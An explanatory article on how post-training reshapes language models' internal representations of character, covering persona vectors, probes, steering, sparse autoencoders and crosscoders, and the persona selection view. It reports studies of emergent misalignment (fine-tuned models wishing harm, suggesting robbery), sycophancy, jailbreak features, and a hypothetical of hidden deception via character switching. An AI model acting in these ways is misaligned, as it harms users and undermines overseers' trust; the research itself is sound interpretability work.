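# What post-training does to a language model's internal representations of character and values

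## How a trait or a value is found inside a model, and what can happen to it

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train AI assistants in two phases. Pretraining on an enormous body of writing produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any text in almost any voice. *Post-training*, which covers all later training, turns the base model into a *chat model* (also called an "instruct model"), which answers questions in a steady and recognisable manner. It is usually polite, declines some requests, and tends to avoid taking sides in politics.

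Most descriptions of that manner come from reading what chat models write. Researchers can also compare the numbers that a base model and its chat model compute internally to see what the second phase of training changed. To do this, they need a way to identify how those numbers represent courtesy, honesty or party politics.

### From a base model to a chat model

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and pretraining teaches them only to predict the next token from the ones before it. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert says pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and illustrates the result with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on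 the same base, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses example prompts paired with the replies that the developer would like to see. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the reply. This is the pretraining task again on a narrower diet. It makes the demonstrated replies likelier, and contains no examples of what to avoid.

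Preference training does contain them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people (or, often now, other models) pick the better of two replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model without straying too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves:

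$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function $g(y)$ measures how much more likely a reply has become since then, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the comparison with the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred reply, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises that of the rejected one.

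The preference pairs don't have to reflect anyone's considered judgement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of the 260,000 pairs for the open model OLMo 3 combine a reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, and that the large model's reply is labelled as better.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with a rule that a program can check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a training set made up of school and competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. None of this material is about manners or morals, so any effect of RLVR on a model's character is presumably a side effect.

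OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Llama 3.1, the subject of many base-chat comparisons, was post-trained differently. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a study of partisanship in that model, notes that Meta used several rounds of SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (generating several replies and training on the best), with no reinforcement learning. Two papers that report "the effect of post-training" may therefore be reporting the effects of rather different training methods.

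### Activations and directions

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Its contents for one token at one layer are an *activation*, which one can picture as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

A *direction* is a line through that space. An activation $\mathbf{h}$ has a position along this line, called its projection, which is $s = \mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is a vector of length 1 pointing along the line. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. Experiments have found that a trait such as rudeness often lies along a line, at least approximately, though nothing guarantees this. The methods below all rely on this finding.

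The simplest way to get a trait's direction is to subtract two averages. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, do this for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous). They prompt a model to write text that shows the trait and text that shows its opposite. A second model grades every text from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and texts that miss the threshold of 50 drop out. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of the surviving texts, at one chosen layer $\ell$, and take the difference:

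$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}_\ell - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}_\ell$$

The result is a *persona vector*. Features that the two sets of texts share, such as topic and grammar, largely cancel out. The vector represents the trait and anything correlated with it in those texts. If rude replies are also shorter, for example, the vector partly represents length.

The same subtraction also works for things not usually considered personality traits. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies it to altruistic and selfish answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to short scenes of moral wrongdoing, contrasted with scenes of merely unconventional behaviour.

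Another way to find a direction is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a logistic regression at every layer to predict the author's party. At layer 18, the probe would give a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. The probe's weights form a direction, which can also be used to score other texts. A good probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses that information.

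*Steering* tests for use. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, and checks whether the text changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_\ell}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_\ell \rVert},$$

where $\mu_\ell$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so $c = 0.5$ means a push half as long as the activation itself. A shove of that size might disturb a model whatever its direction. They therefore also pushed along random directions, and along vectors computed from the same texts with the trait labels shuffled. Both controls left the trait scores near zero or below, while the real vectors moved them three to ten times as much. Steering does have an awkward dial: too small a push does nothing, and too large a push wrecks the prose.

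All of these methods start from a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A *sparse autoencoder* starts from the activations. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

The number $f_i$ gives the strength of entry $i$ (a "feature" or "latent"), and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Tam's dictionary has 32,768 entries, of which 64 are active at a time. To learn what an entry stands for, people read the texts that activate it most. The thirty tweets that most activated one of Tam's entries all had a Republican slant, and their shared theme was attacks on President Biden. A dictionary can only contain entries that were useful for representing its training text, and Tam's was trained only on congressional tweets. The sum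 is also never exact, so part of every activation remains unexplained.

### Five changes that training could make

In an imaginary base model with a two-dimensional activation space, rude replies have an average activation of (3, 0), polite replies (−3, 0), and default replies, where the prompt asks for neither, (0, 0). The persona vector for rudeness is (3, 0) − (−3, 0) = (6, 0). The second coordinate is unused. Post-training could change this arrangement in at least five ways.

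The default can *shift* along the old direction. It moves to (−2.5, 0) while rude and polite replies stay where they were, so the chat model is almost as polite unprompted as the base model was when asked to be. Work on the Assistant Axis looks for this kind of position. The axis is the direction from the average of many role-played characters to the model's default one.

*Compression* moves the two groups of activations closer together. Rude replies now average (1, 0) and polite ones (−1, 0). The concept still lies along the same line, but the activations span a third of the old distance.

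In *rotation*, the concept moves to another direction. Rude replies move to (0, 3) and polite ones to (0, −3). The chat model still distinguishes them as sharply as before, but it now uses the second coordinate, which had no meaning before.

*Addition* does not move rude and polite replies, but it moves the default to (0, 4). The chat model has gained a direction that the base model did not use, perhaps for speaking as an AI system, and the old direction is intact.

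*Disconnection* leaves every point where it was. When the chat model reads a rude text, its activations still average (3, 0), but the later layers no longer turn that coordinate into rude writing.

Three measurements can largely distinguish these. *Cosine similarity* is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of length. The *variance of projections* measures how widely rude and polite replies spread along the old direction. The third is *steering*, in which the experimenter adds (3, 0) to the default, enough to make the base model rude.

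| Change | Cosine of base and chat persona vectors | Variance of the two ends along the old direction | Default after a push of (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1 | 9 | rude |
| Shift | 1 | 9 | middling, at (0.5, 0) |
| Compression | 1 | 1 | rude, beyond the rude average |
| Rotation | 0 | 0 | no ruder |
| Addition | 1 | 9 | rude, at (3, 4) |
| Disconnection | 1 | 9 | no ruder |

Cosine similarity detects only rotation. Variance detects compression, and only steering detects disconnection. A shift is clearest in the average projection of the default replies, which is not in the table and falls from 0 to −2.5. Steering also detects the shift, since reaching the rude average now takes a push of 5.5.

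Addition, in which post-training creates a new direction, is the hardest change to detect because every measurement along the old direction looks normal. The change appears on a second axis, where the base model had no variance and the chat model has some. Crosscoders (dictionaries trained on both models at once) can help find that axis among 4,096 when researchers don't know where to look.

Several of these changes can look alike in an experiment. Rotation reduces the variance along the old direction to zero, so an experimenter who measures only that direction may report total compression. Steering along the old direction fails after either rotation or disconnection. To tell these two apart, the experimenter can compute the chat model's own persona vector and steer along that, which works after rotation but fails after disconnection.

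Intermediate cosines are ambiguous too. If the cosine is 0.71, the rude average may have turned by 45 degrees without changing length, to about (2.1, 2.1), or it may have kept its old coordinate and gained a new one, at (3, 3). The projection on the old direction is 2.1 in the first case and still 3 in the second.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.4 is a strong resemblance by that standard. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed the evil vector in a single base model from character descriptions, from dialogues and from stories, and every pair of the resulting vectors had a cosine below 0.5, even though all of them steered the model towards evil. A cosine of 0.5 between a base model's vector and a chat model's therefore does not prove that post-training rotated the vector, particularly if the prompts differed.

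*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports most of these tests on real models. It computes a truthfulness direction by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. The results suggest that post-training barely changed this direction in Llama 3.1 8B, where the base and chat directions had a high cosine similarity. A probe built from the base model's activations separated true from false statements about cities in the chat model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the chat model's own probe. When used to steer the chat model, the base direction scored 0.90 and the chat model's own direction 0.88, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect.

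For refusal, however, the base and chat models' directions had a very low cosine similarity. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the chat model made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, whereas adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The results suggest that it rotates the direction.

Rotation is probably not the full explanation, though. The base direction had little effect even in the base model, where removing it only lowered refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 17%. It also worked fairly well in a separate model whose only post-training was SFT, where adding it produced refusals in 85% of harmless cases. And the paper cites earlier work in which a chat model's refusal direction did transfer back to its base model, which would be surprising if that direction had been inactive there.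 Some mixture of rotation and a weak base direction that later training strengthened would fit these results better than rotation alone.

### What makes a comparison unfair

Base models and chat models are hard to compare because they expect different input. Chat models receive each conversation inside a *chat template*, special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Base models have not been trained to use this template. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered chat-formatted prompts with gibberish, so the comparison used plain prompts for the base model and the template for the chat model. On questions inviting introspection, the word "philosophy" appeared at a rate of 34% in the chat model and under 9% in the base model. According to the paper, this gap mixes the effects of post-training and the template.

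One remedy is to remove the chat template from both models. *LLM DNA* (2025), which fingerprints models to trace their descent, became 1 to 3% more accurate when it gave chat models plain text without the template. But people rarely use chat models that way, and part of a model's character may appear only with the template. *As a Language Model* (2026) takes an approach that seems better. It runs models both with and without the template, which separates the effect of the format from the effect of the changed weights.

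The wording of the two prompts can also differ. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B the same phrasing as the base model but kept the chat template. It looked for the attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) behind agreement with a user's stated opinion. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late ones were the same in both models. The top early heads in the chat model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, though the template could account for some of that increase.

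Base models also don't reliably follow instructions, so a request to "be rude" may produce nothing usable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues work around this by having the model continue a text about a character called Alex. The prompt describes Alex as someone who means harm and stops at "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", leaving the base model to continue. Du and colleagues instead show the model four worked examples, two of true statements and two of false ones, before the statement being tested.

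Worked examples in a prompt can also bias a model's answers, and the same examples can shift a base model's answers more than a chat model's. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked models to list four properties of abstract concepts. With one example, more than half of the base models' outputs were unusable, so the prompt needed three examples. When the two extra examples favoured one kind of property, the base models' answers moved 6 to 8 percentage points in that direction, while the chat models' answers moved only 3 to 4.

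A probe trained on only one model can also mislead when it is used to compare two. Tam's party direction comes from the chat model alone. Along it, the scores of 84 test prompts have a standard deviation of 0.235 in the base model and 0.07 in the chat model. Tam warns in a footnote that the base model's scores should not be read as partisan, so this difference is not clear evidence of compression. The base model might store party somewhere else, and its wide spread along this direction could come partly from something unrelated. Training a second probe on the base model and comparing the two would show whether the party representation was compressed.

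Finally, Yu and colleagues report that the scale of projections varies by orders of magnitude across model families and layers, so raw distances mean little. If post-training divided every activation in the toy model by three, rude and polite replies would land on (1, 0) and (−1, 0), exactly as they do under compression, but nothing of substance would have changed.

They divide the distance between two groups by the scatter within them. If individual rude replies scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1.5, the base model's separation is 6 / 1.5 = 4. Uniform shrinking reduces the distance and the scatter together, so the separation is 2 / 0.5, which is still 4. Real compression reduces the distance but leaves the scatter unchanged, so the separation drops to 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3. The factor $\mu_\ell$ in the steering formula makes a similar correction for scale, because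 a push of fixed length has less effect in a model with larger activations.

### Three views of what post-training does

The selection view holds that pretraining produces a model capable of many characters and that post-training picks one of them. In the toy model, this is mainly a shift. The creation view holds that post-training builds features that the base model lacked or did not use, so we should find addition and perhaps rotation. The muting view, which Tam defends for party politics, holds that post-training leaves the old directions in place and weakens their effect on what the model writes, through compression, disconnection or both.

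More than one of these views can be true of the same model. If a direction from the base model still steers the chat model, that is evidence against disconnection and against a complete rotation of that trait, but something new could still have appeared elsewhere. Different views can also hold for different traits, as truthfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B show.

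## The view that post-training selects a character the base model already has

The main defence of the selection view comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting text well requires modelling the people in it. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. The same goes for a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum. They conclude that pretraining teaches a model to imitate a huge cast of characters, or *personas*, including real people, invented people and AI systems, and that post-training refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character that answers the user.

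### Training examples as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* breaks the claim into four parts. First, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas, which includes hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Second, each post-training example, a prompt $x$ with a reply $y$, is evidence that raises the weight of hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer $x$ with $y$ and lowers the weight of the others. Third, the model still has a distribution over personas after post-training, so the conversation can shift the character further. Fourth, the best way to predict what an AI assistant will do is to ask what this character would do.

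The second part resembles Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{persona}) \, P(\text{persona})$$

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being a careful expert, 5% to it being malicious and 5% to it being a joker. When a user asks for ordinary code, the expert leaves a security hole 1% of the time, the malicious character 40% and the joker 20%. After one training example with a security hole, the probability of the expert drops to 23%, while that of the malicious character rises to 51% and that of the joker to 26%. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three would have supplied it about equally often, so the probabilities would hardly have changed.

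Betley and colleagues found something similar in real models in 2025. A chat model fine-tuned to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people when answering questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. When the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code, the broader bad behaviour didn't appear, as we would expect from the sums above.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the general idea is new. Its best-known earlier statement is *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which treats a base model as a simulator and the characters in its text as the things it simulates. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is related but has more to do with skill and style than with character. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment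 training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. Their evidence was that a model with 65 billion parameters gave good answers after fine-tuning on only 1,000 well-chosen examples. Neither the essay nor the work proposing the hypothesis included measurements of activations.

### What selection predicts about activations

If post-training selects a character, a base model should already have all the "ingredients" of the chat model's persona, as *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) puts it. This implies roughly four predictions about activations.

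| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A dictionary learned from the base model also describes the chat model's activations | Much of the chat model's activity falls outside the dictionary |
| Features that are active when the Assistant speaks are also active on stories about people in similar situations | The Assistant has its own features, unrelated to those for other characters |
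| Training that changes the character moves activations along directions from the base model | The change runs along directions that the base model did not use |
| A push along suitable directions makes the base model act as the Assistant | No such push works |

On the first prediction, Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model work well, though not perfectly, on its chat model. On the second, they list features that the Assistant shares with characters in stories. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku activates both on descriptions of people panicking and when someone threatens to shut the model down. Another, in Claude Opus 4.5, activates both on stories about people who hide their thoughts and when the model withholds information.

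All of this evidence may be biased, because features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those a model learns later. If so, researchers will find the pretraining features more often, and the selection view will look better supported than it is.

The view is hard to refute from behaviour alone. Chat models sometimes answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and certain strings of gibberish make them comply with harmful requests. No human character behaves like that. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is trying to portray a humanlike Assistant and doing it badly, as a drunk author would write a character badly. This could well be right, but the same reply would explain almost any odd behaviour, so evidence for or against the view has to come mostly from tests on activations.

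### Persona features in emergent misalignment

The most detailed test of the third prediction comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat model GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 requests with bad replies. Some sets contained insecure code, and others contained wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then gave each model 44 prompts designed to reveal malicious or unethical tendencies. When asked for quick ways to make money, the GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

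To find what had changed inside the model, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries on the middle-layer activations of the GPT-4o *base* model as it read pretraining documents. They then applied it to the chat model before and after the bad-advice training, and ranked the entries by how much more active each had become on the 44 prompts. Finally, they steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 entries and kept the ten that most strongly controlled its misbehaviour.

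The strongest of the ten is the "toxic persona" latent. On web text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a German fighter pilot reminiscing about firing on a crowded market square. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced replies in the style of a comic villain. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour, almost completely in the insecure-code model but less in the one that gave bad legal advice. The change in this latent's activation alone separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation was already rising when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the models still scored zero for misalignment.

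Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which contains far less information than thousands of written examples. They suggest that the training was "perhaps tapping into a representation already present in the model". The model's reasoning sometimes referred to a character, for instance a "bad boy persona".

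The dictionary came from the base model, however, so this search could not have found features that later training built. The experiment shows that features already in the base model are enough to cause the behaviour and to suppress much of it, but new features might also contribute.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open chat models. For the Llama and Qwen models, they used dictionaries trained on the chat models themselves, which avoids this problem but can't show that the features date from pretraining. The pattern was similar: features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions) became more active, while features for refusal and for being an assistant became less active. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single jailbreak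 feature made 62% of replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% from the bad-advice training itself. Steering with features picked at random from the same candidates had almost no effect.

Researchers then tried to trace the harmful features to their source by searching a million web documents for those that activated the features most. These documents repeatedly contained stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on them did not reliably make the models misbehave, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did.

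That is awkward for a crude version of the selection view, in which any villainous text should strengthen the villain. Marks and colleagues can reasonably answer that the evidence has to be about the Assistant, and a web page about a tyrant is not evidence about who answers the user's questions. They cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German without having seen any examples.

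But this explanation doesn't cover every case. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad replies that people had written, including real code with security flaws and poor solutions to maths problems, and the toxic persona latent barely activated. Honest mistakes may be weak evidence of malice. Vetter and colleagues suspect instead that the structure of the replies, or phrasing typical of language models, plays an important part.

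A larger gap is that both studies briefly train a finished chat model, which is a much smaller change than turning a base model into a chat model. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, comes closer to studying the Assistant itself. It uses the same base-model dictionary to find latents that became *less* active after bad-advice training. The latent whose activity fell most is most active on web pages that explain things or advise consumers. In conversations, it is the most active latent on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Increasing its activity again brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their replies incoherent.

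So the base model already had a feature for a helpful, explanatory voice, and the chat model uses it at the start of its response. This is good evidence for selection, but it doesn't show how much of the Assistant that one feature accounts for.

### An assistant made without changing the weights

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* tests the fourth prediction directly. The researcher froze all the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 36-layer model with about four billion parameters, and trained only steering vectors, using either one per layer or three per layer at different points. These setups have about 92,000 or 276,000 trainable parameters. The researcher trained the vectors as in SFT, on example conversations from the Tülu 3 training data.

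Unlike persona vectors, these can take whatever values lower the loss. The model adds them to its activations whatever the prompt is.

The steered model followed instructions and consistently referred to itself as an AI assistant. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded its responses to 25 tasks on instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and whether it ended its turn properly. The steered model's scores approached those of Qwen's own chat model. Its main weakness was that it tended to continue past the end of its turn and write the user's next message. With one set of vectors, trained on 1,250 conversations, it usually completed six to eight exchanges before this happened. The researcher concludes that post-training may mostly select and reinforce patterns that the base model already has.

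Some details suggest that the vectors' effect is messier than switching on an Assistant character. At three times their normal strength, the vectors tended to make the model write in Spanish. When the researcher reversed them, the model still produced conversation but was much worse at ending its turns, so some of the conversational behaviour must come from the layout of the prompt rather than the vectors. Base models have also long been able to play an assistant when given a few sample dialogues, and recent ones have presumably been trained on plenty of chatbot transcripts from the web. Qwen3-4B-Base may therefore have learned the Assistant character partly from the output of earlier chat models. If so, the result can't show how the first chat models got their character.

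### The same parts before and after post-training

Comparing the components of a base model and its chat model provides a different kind of evidence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, from September 2026, found that largely the same attention heads cause agreement with a stated opinion in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. To measure a head's effect, the researchers ran the model on a question with no opinion in the prompt and saved the head's output. They then substituted that output into a second run, in which the prompt asserted a wrong answer, and scored how far the model returned to its original choice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

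The ten strongest early heads in the chat model, which carry the opinion, had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. A similar test on the late heads, which retrieve the answer, gave 0.118 in the chat model and 0.117 in the base model.

The chat template is a less likely explanation for the early heads' increase than it first seemed. The format changed for the late heads too, but their effects stayed the same, so the template would have to affect the early heads specifically. Choosing the ten heads that are strongest in the chat model biases the comparison towards that model, but across all the early heads, an effect in the base model still corresponded to one about a third larger in the chat model.

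Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base model already had and given it a new social use, which counts against the idea that post-training builds the machinery of sycophancy from nothing. It is less clear whether this supports the view that post-training selects a *character*. The base model's prompt gave the wrong answer as a bare statement, "The answer is (B)", because "I" and "you" don't reliably refer to the model and the user before post-training. A base model that goes along with such a statement is relying on the text in its prompt, which is different from flattering someone.

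*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested how models represent emotion. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. In one, a woman's kitchen table is set for two, with one plate untouched and a photo and a small urn across from her seat. Keeman trained probes on three base models from the Llama and Gemma families and on the chat version of each. In all six models, the probes ranked emotional scenes above neutral ones at least 99.9% of the time.

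Telling eight emotions apart was a little harder. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.988 for the base version of Llama 3 8B and 0.981 for the chat version. For Gemma 2 9B, they scored 0.989 and 0.987. Pretraining alone therefore teaches a model to represent emotions, and Keeman takes this as direct support for the persona selection model.

The support seems fairly weak. Under both rival views, a base model could also be expected to recognise grief, since novels and news reports are full of it. Keeman also trained a separate probe for each model, so equal scores show that both versions contain the information but not that they store it along the same direction. Post-training did change how the information was arranged: a measure of how tightly scenes cluster by emotion roughly doubled in Llama 3 8B, from 0.044 to 0.091, and fell in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.089 to 0.038. Finally,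 recognising an emotion in a text is a skill, whereas the persona selection model is about the traits of the character who replies.

### From what a base model can do to what post-training does

The trained steering vectors show that the base model can be steered into something like the Assistant, but not that post-training works the same way. Ordinary post-training can change billions of weights and could produce similar behaviour by other means. The researcher who trained the vectors thought their small size relative to the models' activations suggested "very different mechanisms". The vectors start at a length of about 0.5 and mostly shrink in later layers, while activations in both the base and chat models have lengths of 400 to 1,000 after the first few layers.

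The experiment also lacks a control. A few hundred thousand trained numbers might be enough to teach a model something new, so success wouldn't prove that the Assistant was already in the base model. One could train vectors of the same size to produce a behaviour that no base model has met, such as following an invented etiquette. If they worked just as well, the original result would be weak evidence for selection. It would also be useful to test whether the trained vectors point the same way as the average difference between the chat model's activations and the base model's on the same conversations.

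Marks and colleagues give a general reason to expect post-training to select an existing character. A network that can already portray thousands of characters can easily fit the post-training data by portraying one of them. Nearly all of that data consists of dialogues in which someone knowledgeable and polite helps a user, and such people are common in pretraining text. Gradient descent probably favours reusing existing capabilities, as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands.

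Work on persona vectors supports this view. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a model's activations shift along the same directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy when a prompt asks for the trait and when fine-tuning instils it. A prompt can only bring out what a model already has, so fine-tuning that moves the model along the same direction is probably doing something similar. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found working persona vectors in OLMo 3 after only 0.22% of pretraining, long before post-training begins.

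Tice and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining data. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems made the assistant behave worse after post-training, and adding more descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. This is stronger evidence than the steering vector results, because these assistants went through real post-training.

Reuse of the base model's existing representations is therefore the more likely explanation for traits that are common in human writing, such as malice, flattery or patience in explaining things. It is less convincing for behaviour that few people in the pretraining data show.

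### What post-training can add to a character

Marks and colleagues accept that post-training also teaches the model some things it didn't learn in pretraining. No character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so Claude has to learn it in post-training, which they describe as the model learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. They also expect some desirable traits to be rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with shutdown or cooperating with many copies of oneself, and they recommend writing new stories about AI systems with these traits and adding them to the training data.

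Marks and colleagues reject the strictest version of their own view, on which fine-tuning only reweights the base model's predictions, partly because of an experiment with a coin flip. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin will decide its task. Heads means a probability puzzle, which the model prefers, and tails means a plan to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the user reports the result, so the model has to continue the user's turn. It writes "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model typically split the probability about evenly. If post-training had only selected the character who speaks in the Assistant's turn, it should not have changed the predicted result of the flip. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may influence everything the model writes.

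Post-training might also build a new mechanism that switches between characters the base model already has. In one example, a model can portray Alice, whose knowledge ends in 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, but the system still deceives the user. A researcher who looked only for a dishonesty feature could miss this deception.

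Researchers have not settled how much post-training generally teaches a model, and Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn ciphers that are uncommon in pretraining data. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities. Marks and colleagues expect longer post-training to leave more room for new abilities, although they did not find their account a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

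They also acknowledge that some features appear only in chat models, including features for refusing requests and for answering questions about the model's own emotions. They leave open whether these features extend the Assistant's character or were learned from scratch.

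## The view that post-training creates new features

Refusal is the most obvious candidate for something that post-training adds. People in books and on web forums often decline requests, but few of them answer all of a stranger's questions except the dangerous ones. A base model has therefore seen few examples from which to learn when such a person would refuse.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses harmful requests, such as one to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. They also analysed 200 other harmful prompts, and they describe two connected groups of features. Features in the first group each activate on a particular danger, such as backdoors in software, and mostly on ordinary prose. These feed into general features that activate on many kinds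 of harmful request, typically in a conversation with an assistant. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model about separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects these to form a "harmful request" feature that triggers refusal.

In a modest version of the creation view, post-training builds a new feature from parts the base model already has. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features, which supports this view but is weak evidence on its own. Pretraining text contains few examples of an assistant refusing a request, so such a dictionary could miss a refusal feature even if the base model had one.

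A fairer method is to train one dictionary on both models' activations from the same text, including conversations. The crosscoder does this, and most of the evidence for the creation view comes from it.

### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. The base model and the chat model read the same text. For each token, the researchers take one activation from each model at the same layer, $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}$. An encoder combines the two into a single strength for each latent $i$:

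$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_i^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{e}_i^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} + b_i\big)$$

The vectors $\mathbf{e}_i$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent therefore has only one strength per token, which applies to both models. It has two output vectors, however, and the crosscoder uses a different one to rebuild each model's activation:

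$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$$

This is much like training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the two activations laid end to end, so that two lists of 4,096 numbers become one list of 8,192. Training reduces

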